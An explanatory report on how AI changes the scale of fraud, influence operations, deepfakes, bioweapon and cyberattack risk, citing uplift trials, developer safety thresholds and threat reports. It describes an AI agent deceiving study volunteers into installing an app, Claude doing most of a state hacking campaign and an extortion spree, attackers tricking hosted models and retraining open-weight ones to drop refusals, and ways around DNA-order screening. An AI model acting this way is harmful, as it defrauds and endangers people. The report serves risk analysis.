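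Newer work looks at phishing emails that AI tailors to one person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied emails that draw on the target's public social media data. Researchers can't ethically send people convincing attacks and see who loses money, so participants rated emails for suspiciousness instead. One group rated three AI-written phishing emails and another rated three real ones from an industry database, each set mixed with two harmless emails. Experiments like these can estimate how much more persuasive a message becomes, but they don't measure the rest of the fraud, such as getting into the account and moving the money before the bank notices.

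### Automating the romance scam

The best evidence on a whole criminal business comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting. In this fraud, a scammer spends weeks becoming a victim's friend or partner, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia.

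The work has three stages. Junior workers send out opening messages and drop anyone who seems poor or wary. They then follow scripts to chat with the remaining targets every day and build trust. Once a target trusts them, they hand the target over to senior specialists, who get the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get suggested replies, and used it to polish their tone and translate into languages they didn't speak. A few operations were testing whether AI could let one worker talk to several victims at once. None had fully automated the trust-building stage, mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than the AI.

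Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do that stage alone. For a week, 22 volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent made typing errors, waited before it replied and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (roughly four) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

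The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps with different excuses. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, while real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. So the AI may have had weaker competition than it would in a scam compound. But a syndicate would still want the AI if it were only about as good as a person, as long as it was cheaper.

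If AI took over all the chatting in the Myanmar division, about 39 people could run an operation that used to need 300. The amount of fraud could stay the same or grow while the number of people committing it fell by 87%. Headcount is also an odd measure here, because so many of the workers are victims of the syndicate.

Growth in losses would then depend on the senior specialists who handle the final stage. Insiders said syndicates consider this stage too important to leave to a machine, because it takes improvisation and one mistake can waste weeks of work. If AI delivers twice as many trusting victims, the syndicate needs more specialists, or faster ones, to defraud them all. Total losses would level off at the amount that small group could handle, until AI could do their job too.

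### Influence campaigns and the limits of attention

The bottleneck for political propaganda is instead getting people to pay attention. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned, both of which Antoniuk (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

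Russian operators ran a fake research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They recruited local people, who apparently did not know who they were working for and wrote much of the published research. The operators used ChatGPT for other work, including forging "leaked" documents and writing scripts for audio recordings. The resulting claims were mainly meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some spread far enough that officials denied them.

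The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

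AI can multiply comments more easily than any other part of this work, but the comments achieved the least. The campaigns got further when they relied on the credibility of real outlets and researchers, which took months of work. OpenAI noted that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI. The company can only report campaigns that it catches on its own service, so it may have missed a more effective one. Still, these two cases suggest that extra output soon stops adding influence, and that a well-organised group matters more than a large number of people with chatbots.

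### Sexualised deepfakes

A sexualised deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. None of the limits on fraud apply to people who make them for their own use. They don't need to earn anything, so Herley's point about attacks that don't pay doesn't apply. They also don't need a bank, an audience of strangers or a reply from the victim. A teenager with a classmate's photo and the right app can do serious harm in a minute.

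People who make abusive deepfakes don't compete for victims, unlike phishers, who can't steal from an account that another phisher has already emptied. New abusers target their own classmates, colleagues and former partners, most of whom no existing user would have targeted. If one user in a thousand makes an abusive deepfake of one acquaintance, a million users produce 1,000 victims and two million produce 2,000. Better image quality may make each case worse, but a mediocre tool is enough to humiliate or blackmail someone.

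The number of images is a poor guide to the number of victims, because one person can generate thousands of images of the same celebrity and a single website can spread them to millions of viewers. That part of the harm grows with output, much as spam does. Private abuse of people the user knows tracks the number of users most closely.

Many users depend on a few apps, however, so authorities can act against the suppliers instead of chasing each user. The European Union has done this by banning AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which applied from 2 December 2026, also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Banning apps should especially deter casual users, who are the reason the number of victims grows with access. It will do less to stop people who can run an open-weight image model on their own computers.

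### Which harms follow headcount

These are all volume harms, but they respond differently when more people get the same tools and when existing operations do more with them.

| Harm | More people get the same tools | Existing operations increase their output |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost to phishing and scams | Rises less than in proportion, and may even fall | Rises until victims or skilled staff run short |
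| Spam and lost trust in email | Rises little if newcomers can't afford delivery | Rises with the number of messages that get through |
| Political influence | Rises little | Levels off early, because attention is scarce |
| Sexualised deepfakes of acquaintances | Rises roughly in proportion | Rises with the number of people targeted |

The prediction that harm would rise as AI tools reached more criminals, even if the tools stopped improving, fits the evidence on deepfakes much better than the evidence on fraud. For fraud, the more worrying change is cheaper and more capable AI for syndicates that already have fake investment sites, money launderers and specialists who get victims to pay.

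## Does the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons come from many novices or a few experts?

Both groups could be dangerous, but with different weapons. AI could help many more people make an existing pathogen, or help a few experts design one worse than anything in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) links these dangers to two kinds of AI. Large language models can explain published science to people who couldn't otherwise follow it, so they mainly lower the barriers for non-experts. Biological design tools, which learn from data such as protein and gene sequences instead of ordinary text, help specialists design new biological molecules, so they mainly increase the worst harm that experts could do.

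### Chatbots and design tools

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its lead scientist had a PhD in virology but may not have appreciated the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. In June 2023, Sandbrink found that ChatGPT readily explained this difference. The cult had other problems too, but a chatbot could have supplied knowledge that its scientist didn't realize was missing.

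Filling such gaps lets more people do what others already can. If the weapon is a known pathogen that could start a pandemic, this is a single-event harm, so the risk grows with the number of people able and willing to use it. Sandbrink adds that more people may be willing to try if AI makes the laboratory work seem achievable.

Design tools could make the most capable actors more dangerous. Under one hypothesis, evolution forces a trade-off between how easily a pathogen spreads and how deadly it is, and a design tool might help experts escape it. They would still need a lot of skill, time and money, so this harm depends on the most capable actors, at least at first. States could also become more interested in bioweapons if better design made the weapons predictable enough not to endanger a state's own troops. The United States developed bioweapons in the 1960s but left them out of its war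 plans, partly because of that risk.

Sandbrink expected language models to operate the design tools and help people turn designs into physical organisms. More people could then cause more severe harm. In 2023 this was largely speculation, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes some steps towards it. Researchers have used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked. Claude, a language model, has designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. No published study has yet reported researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

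The number of capable people could also grow without AI. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that thousands of people might soon be able to release new pandemics. Identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic takes rare expertise, but once scientists publish the finding and the virus's genome, anyone with the right training could try to make it. Publication would therefore turn a ceiling harm into a single-event harm. A language model could then add to the number of capable people by helping those whose training falls a little short.

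### The thresholds in developers' policies

AI developers make the same distinction in their safety policies. The Anthropic wording below comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, and the OpenAI wording comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer | Threshold for helping novices | Threshold for helping experts |
|---|---|---|
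| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a known or new one with no human involved |

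Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological". CB-1 concerns people with a basic background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses this threshold if it lets the team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

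The CB-2 threshold also depends partly on the number of actors. A model that only matches the world's best specialists doesn't help those specialists do anything worse, but it does let many more well-funded teams work without such a specialist. A model that outdid every specialist would increase the worst harm anyone could cause. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, but for now it tests for this only in AI research.

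Anthropic now treats its leading models as past the first threshold but not the second, CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives this judgement and says that the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. The margin appears to be narrow. Anthropic called its decision on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It again decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

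In November 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. These are hard to repeat for every new model, and Anthropic has been releasing models every few months.

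### Novices at a desk

Evidence on novices depends heavily on whether they answer questions or do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the study, mentioned earlier, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Its 57 participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The AI models were from the first half of 2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

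Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of questions, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that novices became better biologists. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, so novices could gain more just by learning to use the same models better. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

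Earlier trials found smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. By 2025, Anthropic was measuring larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4.

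### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use a chatbot.

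The tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved only a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

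The AI group did do better on smaller measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

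So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Its results still make a very large effect from mid-2025 models look unlikely, at least for novices like these. They had a stocked laboratory and worked on separate, simplified tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and make every stage work together.

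The trial was also much larger than earlier ones. An Anthropic laboratory trial in 2025 had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. Results from a pilot study with ten participants tended to favor AI, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

### Why the novices failed

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not greatly increase the number of capable novices.

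Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

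If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice what it had seemed. Some of this difference may come from selection, since people who choose the right pieces may also be better in the laboratory. But much of the bad advice came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

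The trial is therefore weak evidence about the models people use today. It shows that high scores on biology tests didn't lead to laboratory success in 2025. o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But the high scores didn't lead to success partly because the models made errors, some of which developers have since fixed.

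A small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, used newer models but no laboratory. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with Reflection's model, Beam, and others with a competing model, Kimi K3. Their plans were scored on 14 points, and Reflection reported that the result wasn't statistically significant. Because every novice had one of the two models, even a larger trial of this kind could show only whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3, not how much either helps a novice who would otherwise have had neither.

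### Are skill, materials and intent the real limits?

Sceptics argue that a lack of information never kept the number of capable attackers small. An attacker also needs practical skill, equipment and materials, and has to want to cause a pandemic.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the sceptics treat several skills of very different difficulty as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

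This reply is convincing about how quickly people can learn the basic skills, but less convincing about whether those skills are enough. Most people in the Hong trial had eight weeks of practice, and about 95% still didn't complete three simplified tasks, though five of those without AI did. A determined attacker could take much longer than eight weeks, and a language model can already help with some of the judgement that used to take years to acquire.

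Automation may eventually reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies and deal with some equipment failures. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and they don't show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do dangerous work.

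Lack of intent may be the strongest limit on the risk. Almost nobody wants to start a pandemic, since it could kill the attacker's own family and supporters. But, as in Sotos's model, the risk stays steady only if average willingness to attack falls as fast as the number of capable people rises.

### People with some training

The debate about novices and experts can distract from the people in between, such as biology graduates or scientists from neighbouring fields. They have some laboratory skills, can spot bad advice and know what to ask. They also greatly outnumber the leading specialists. They may matter most for known pathogens.

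| Group | People | Able without AI | Able with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Some training | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

AI multiplies the number of capable novices by ten and the number of capable trained people by only five. But it adds almost nine times as many capable trained people as capable novices, because many more trained people were already close to being capable. If the two groups are equally willing to attack, a trial that tested only novices would miss most of the new danger.

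There is some evidence that people with training gain more. In OpenAI's GPT-4 test, half of the participants were experts with PhDs and half were students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, though neither change was statistically significant. In early 2026, Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists on planning a catastrophic scenario. Those with its Mythos Preview model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. Both tests, like most tests of experts, involved only written work.

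Past attackers also fit this pattern. Aum's lead scientist was a virologist, and a microbiologist who specialised in food production led al-Qaeda's bioweapons effort. Both were trained scientists working outside their expertise, where a language model could help most. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The case involved people with scientific training, though it doesn't prove that they intended to build a weapon.

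### How much forecasters think AI adds

No trial can measure the chance of an attack, so some researchers have asked forecasters to estimate it. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. Assuming an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

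Most of the experts didn't expect that to happen until after 2030, but o3 did it within months of the survey. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the risk was already five times as high by mid-2025. The Hong trial casts doubt on that, because models of the same generation barely helped novices in the laboratory. A high test score may therefore be a weaker sign of risk than the experts assumed. Their forecasts could still be right if the danger comes mainly from trained people, whom the trial didn't test.

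The median estimate fell back to 0.4% when the survey asked the experts to assume that governments required DNA companies to screen their orders and customers, and that AI developers kept their models closed and well protected. The experts evidently thought these safeguards could prevent most of the added risk, though this too was their opinion rather than a measurement.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the Hong trial. They had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, far more than did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

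These forecasters evidently thought that much of the risk lies either with people who are already skilled or in steps that the trial left out. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, but this doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate, given how far off the group's predictions about the trial had been.

### Screening orders for DNA

A person who has a design or a set of instructions still needs physical DNA, and most people would have to buy it. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works against novices whether their instructions came from a well-protected chatbot, an open-weight model without safeguards or a library book, because they have to place the same order in each case.

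Even imperfect screening could therefore greatly reduce the risk from known pathogens. In the earlier example, a million capable people created a 9.5% yearly chance of at least one success. If screening stopped nine in ten of them, the chance would fall to about 1%.

A buyer can avoid screening by ordering from a company that doesn't do it. In late 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, noted that no law required screening and that some suppliers didn't screen. Sandbrink had called for a mandatory screening baseline two years earlier.

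Even companies that do screen can miss things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes several weaknesses:

- An attacker can divide an order among several companies, so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious.
- Design tools can change a dangerous protein so much that it no longer resembles anything in the database.
- Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the order.

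Each has a partial remedy. Companies could share records of suspicious orders, and manufacturers could build screening into the machines. When researchers showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening, they warned the companies first, and updated software caught many more of the proteins. Sandbrink also notes that a redesigned sequence may no longer work, and an attacker would need the skill to test it. But AI agents have beaten the median expert on tests that included evading screening. If general-purpose models give everyone that skill, screening will become less effective against novices.

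A state weapons programme has less need to evade the screening of DNA orders. It can make its own DNA, use existing samples or order through a respectable institute with a plausible reason. A scientist with authorised access to a dangerous pathogen may not need to order anything. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a summary of a policy analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which other countries have to deter instead. Deterrence does little against a lone attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

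## Does the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks come from many attackers or a few strong ones?

Whether the danger comes from many attackers or a few strong ones depends on the target. A cyberattack needs no laboratory or DNA supplier, so an AI model can take an attacker closer to completing the crime than it could take someone trying to make a pathogen. This suggests that large numbers of attackers matter. But only a few strong groups have been a danger to browsers, banks and power grids, because most attackers have never been able to beat their defences. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is bringing some well-defended targets within reach of weaker attackers.

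### Crime, ransomware and state operations

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe groups today's attacks by what the attackers want. Some attackers steal money from individuals through scams, fraud and mass-produced malicious software. Others extort money from organisations with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. States and groups close to them attack other countries to spy, gain influence or cause physical damage.

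The harm from commodity crime against individuals grows with the number of attackers, within the limits already described for fraud. An amateur can still steal a lot. Murray and colleagues mention a California couple who diverted $2.8 million by changing the details on a health insurance invoice.

The harm from ransomware also comes mostly from the volume of attacks, but ransomware takes more skill and organisation. Murray and colleagues describe a typical syndicate as about ten people who seek around $100,000 from a small company or $1 million from a large one. Total losses depend on how many syndicates there are and how many victims each can handle. Occasionally, one attack does damage far out of proportion to the ransom. In 2021, a criminal group's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days.

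Criminals also trade with each other, so weak actors can make strong ones more dangerous. "Initial access brokers" steal passwords and sell them to ransomware syndicates. Even if none of a thousand new brokers could run a ransomware attack, they could still give existing syndicates many more victims.

State operations are the closest to a ceiling harm. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues studied, state hackers cut off power to about a million customers of a large American electricity company. Few organisations could do this, and those few have reasons to hold back. The state in the scenario, for example, wants to do billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain. If AI let extremists do the same, a major blackout would become a single-event harm, and the risk would depend on how many of them wanted to cause one.

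### Nine attack scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published one of the first systematic estimates of how AI changes these risks. They chose nine scenarios from combinations of types of attacker, target and method. For each one, they estimated the four factors described earlier: the number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into as many as 14 steps, using a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and assumed that every step had to work.

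They began with a baseline in which AI gave attackers no real help, based mostly on data from before criminals used it widely. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. "Current" AI meant the best results as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Finally, they ran simulations that drew random values from the range each estimator considered plausible, producing a distribution of yearly losses for each scenario.

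| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly losses with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 amateur | Tricking small organisations into paying false invoices | Higher, with the largest relative increase |
| OC2 individual or tiny group | Stealing data and threatening to publish it | Higher |
| OC2 individual or tiny group | Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 syndicate | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
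| OC3 syndicate | Ransomware against small and medium-sized companies | Higher |
| OC3 syndicate | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| OC4 state group | Sabotaging a regional electricity company | Higher |
| OC4 state group | Sabotaging a large, multi-state electricity company | Higher |
| OC5 state agency | Stealing secrets from a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

Losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from phishing by amateurs rose most, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Otherwise, there was no clear link between an attacker's level and the size of the increase. Losses were even higher when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI model that could solve the hardest tasks on both tests.

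Each increase is relative to its scenario's own baseline, so a large increase in invoice fraud could add less harm than a small one in ransomware.

Some scenarios came in pairs, to test whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger victims. It mostly didn't for ransomware, where the number of syndicates attacking small companies grew but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. As AI improved, more state groups attacked the large electricity company, but the number of successful attacks on the small one increased more.

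### How much each factor contributed

When factors multiply, it's hard to say how much of an increase comes from each one, because the answer depends on the order in which you add them. Suppose an attack causes $100 million of losses a year. AI then doubles the number of attackers, increases attempts per attacker by half and triples the chance of success, while damage per success stays the same. Losses rise ninefold, to $900 million. The extra attackers account for $100 million of the increase if you add them first, but $450 million if you add them last, because they then raise losses from $450 million to $900 million.

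Shapley values, which economists use to divide a shared gain fairly, solve this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues applied them to the logarithm of the losses. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount in any order:

ln 9 = ln 2 + ln 1.5 + ln 3 + ln 1

In this example, the number of attackers accounts for about 32% of the increase, attempts per attacker for 18%, the chance of success for 50% and damage for none. A factor that falls gets a negative share. Murray and colleagues scaled the shares to add up to 100% if you ignore the minus signs.

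No single factor mattered most in all nine scenarios. The most important factor in one could make no difference in another, or even reduce the losses. For example, data theft by individuals and tiny groups had one of the largest increases in the number of attacks, but each attempt became no more likely to succeed.

The number of attempts per actor was never the largest cause of change. The estimators reasoned, among other things, that more attempts raise the risk of getting caught and that an attacker's infrastructure is limited. If they are right, AI won't let one criminal attack a hundred times as many victims just because it does most of the hands-on work.

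### How reliable the estimates are

Most of the estimates came from an AI model. Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and the nine who agreed gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

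When people and Claude estimated the same scenario, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. But Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower. The human estimates sometimes implied an increase in total losses more than ten times as large as Claude's did. The numbers of attackers and attempts are both quantities, so Claude may have underestimated the growth in attacks, which makes it less certain that attempts per actor matter so little.

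The lower losses in two scenarios are also doubtful. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but an intelligence agency could stop using a tool that made its work worse. Claude also tended to ignore the small chance of very large values in the baseline, which lowered the average even when its best guess barely changed.

Even the figure of seven out of nine needs some care, because Murray and colleagues picked scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They excluded attacks that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Their method struggles with those cases anyway, because it multiplies the current number of attackers, and the result is always zero if nobody carries out the attack today.

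They also left out any improvements defenders might make in response, which could make the estimates too high. They assumed that attackers could use the AI's full capabilities, and they advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI has improved greatly since October 2025, so the study is more useful for how it divides up the problem than as an estimate of today's risk.

### Two attackers who used Claude

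Two cases from 2025 suggest that attempts per actor may matter more than the estimates imply. In its August *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic described a lone criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, choose what to steal and decide how much to demand, which might otherwise have taken a team.

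In November, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude's results sometimes included things it hadn't actually found, so the operators still had to check them.

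In both the state-linked and the criminal case, AI increased how much one actor could do, without clearly raising the limit of what anyone could do. The state-linked group mostly used existing hacking tools. AI mainly saved it labour, so it could attack more organisations with the same staff. The criminal also gained the ability to attack many victims in a short time. The simple version of the distinction would instead predict that AI lets the amateur take part and lets the state do something new.

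Being able to run more operations matters most for strong actors. A thousand extra amateurs might never break into a well-defended ministry, but a capable state group that can run ten times as many operations could break into several. A count of actors would not show that change, nor would a measure of only the hardest attack the best actor can carry out.

These cases may not be typical, however. Anthropic found both attackers because they used its hosted model, and someone who attacks dozens of organisations is easier to notice than someone who attacks one. Others may have used AI for a single difficult attack and never been caught.

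### Mythos Preview and the skill of building exploits

By April 2026, Anthropic was more worried about the ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw to do something the software's owner hasn't allowed. A known flaw may still be hard to exploit, because modern software has several layers of protection, and getting through them all has usually required rare expertise.

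*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly AI got better at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in an older version of Firefox into working exploits, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and attributed the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

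*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of Mythos Preview on two new sets of problems. ExploitBench uses 41 since-fixed flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part of the browser with 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so with any of them in the same set-up. ExploitGym has 898 problems, each based on a flaw in widely used software. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of them within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

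Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that a model's ability to build complete attacks concerned them more than its ability to find flaws. This concern was a main reason Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. On this view, the danger comes from the most capable model, because one that can exploit flaws in every major browser and operating system could let its users attack targets that had been safe from almost everyone.

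The tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. ExploitBench gave the model both the flawed software and the fix, and the ExploitGym results came from software with some of its usual protections switched off. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real software that had its protections in place, so the concern didn't depend only on simplified tests.

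Mythos Preview would also help non-experts. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. If anyone could use such a model freely, more people could attack well-defended software, and the best attackers could do more.

### Saxe's case for worrying about the weaker model

In June 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that could work on long tasks by itself. Saxe argued that GLM-5.2, though weaker than Mythos Preview, was a more urgent danger because attackers could use it without anyone watching.

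Until then, Saxe wrote, attackers who wanted a capable AI agent had to use a hosted model. They could create fake accounts and trick the model into helping, but the developer would have a record of their methods and targets. Saxe thought this risk had kept many of them from using AI agents seriously. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 on private hardware and retrain it to accept every request. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords and malicious software.

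Saxe also doubted that an inability to build exploits was holding most criminals back. An attack involves many tasks, including choosing victims, moving through their networks, writing small programs and negotiating payment. An AI agent that is fairly good at all of them could be more useful to a ransomware syndicate than one that is excellent at building exploits. The 2025 cases support this, because neither attacker depended on an AI that could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

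GLM-5.2's test results also support this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which had almost never turned the Firefox flaws into working exploits. So GLM-5.2 probably added little to what attackers could do against the best-defended software. But the lone criminal had extorted 17 organisations with a model from 2025, which suggests that GLM-5.2 was easily good enough for that kind of crime.

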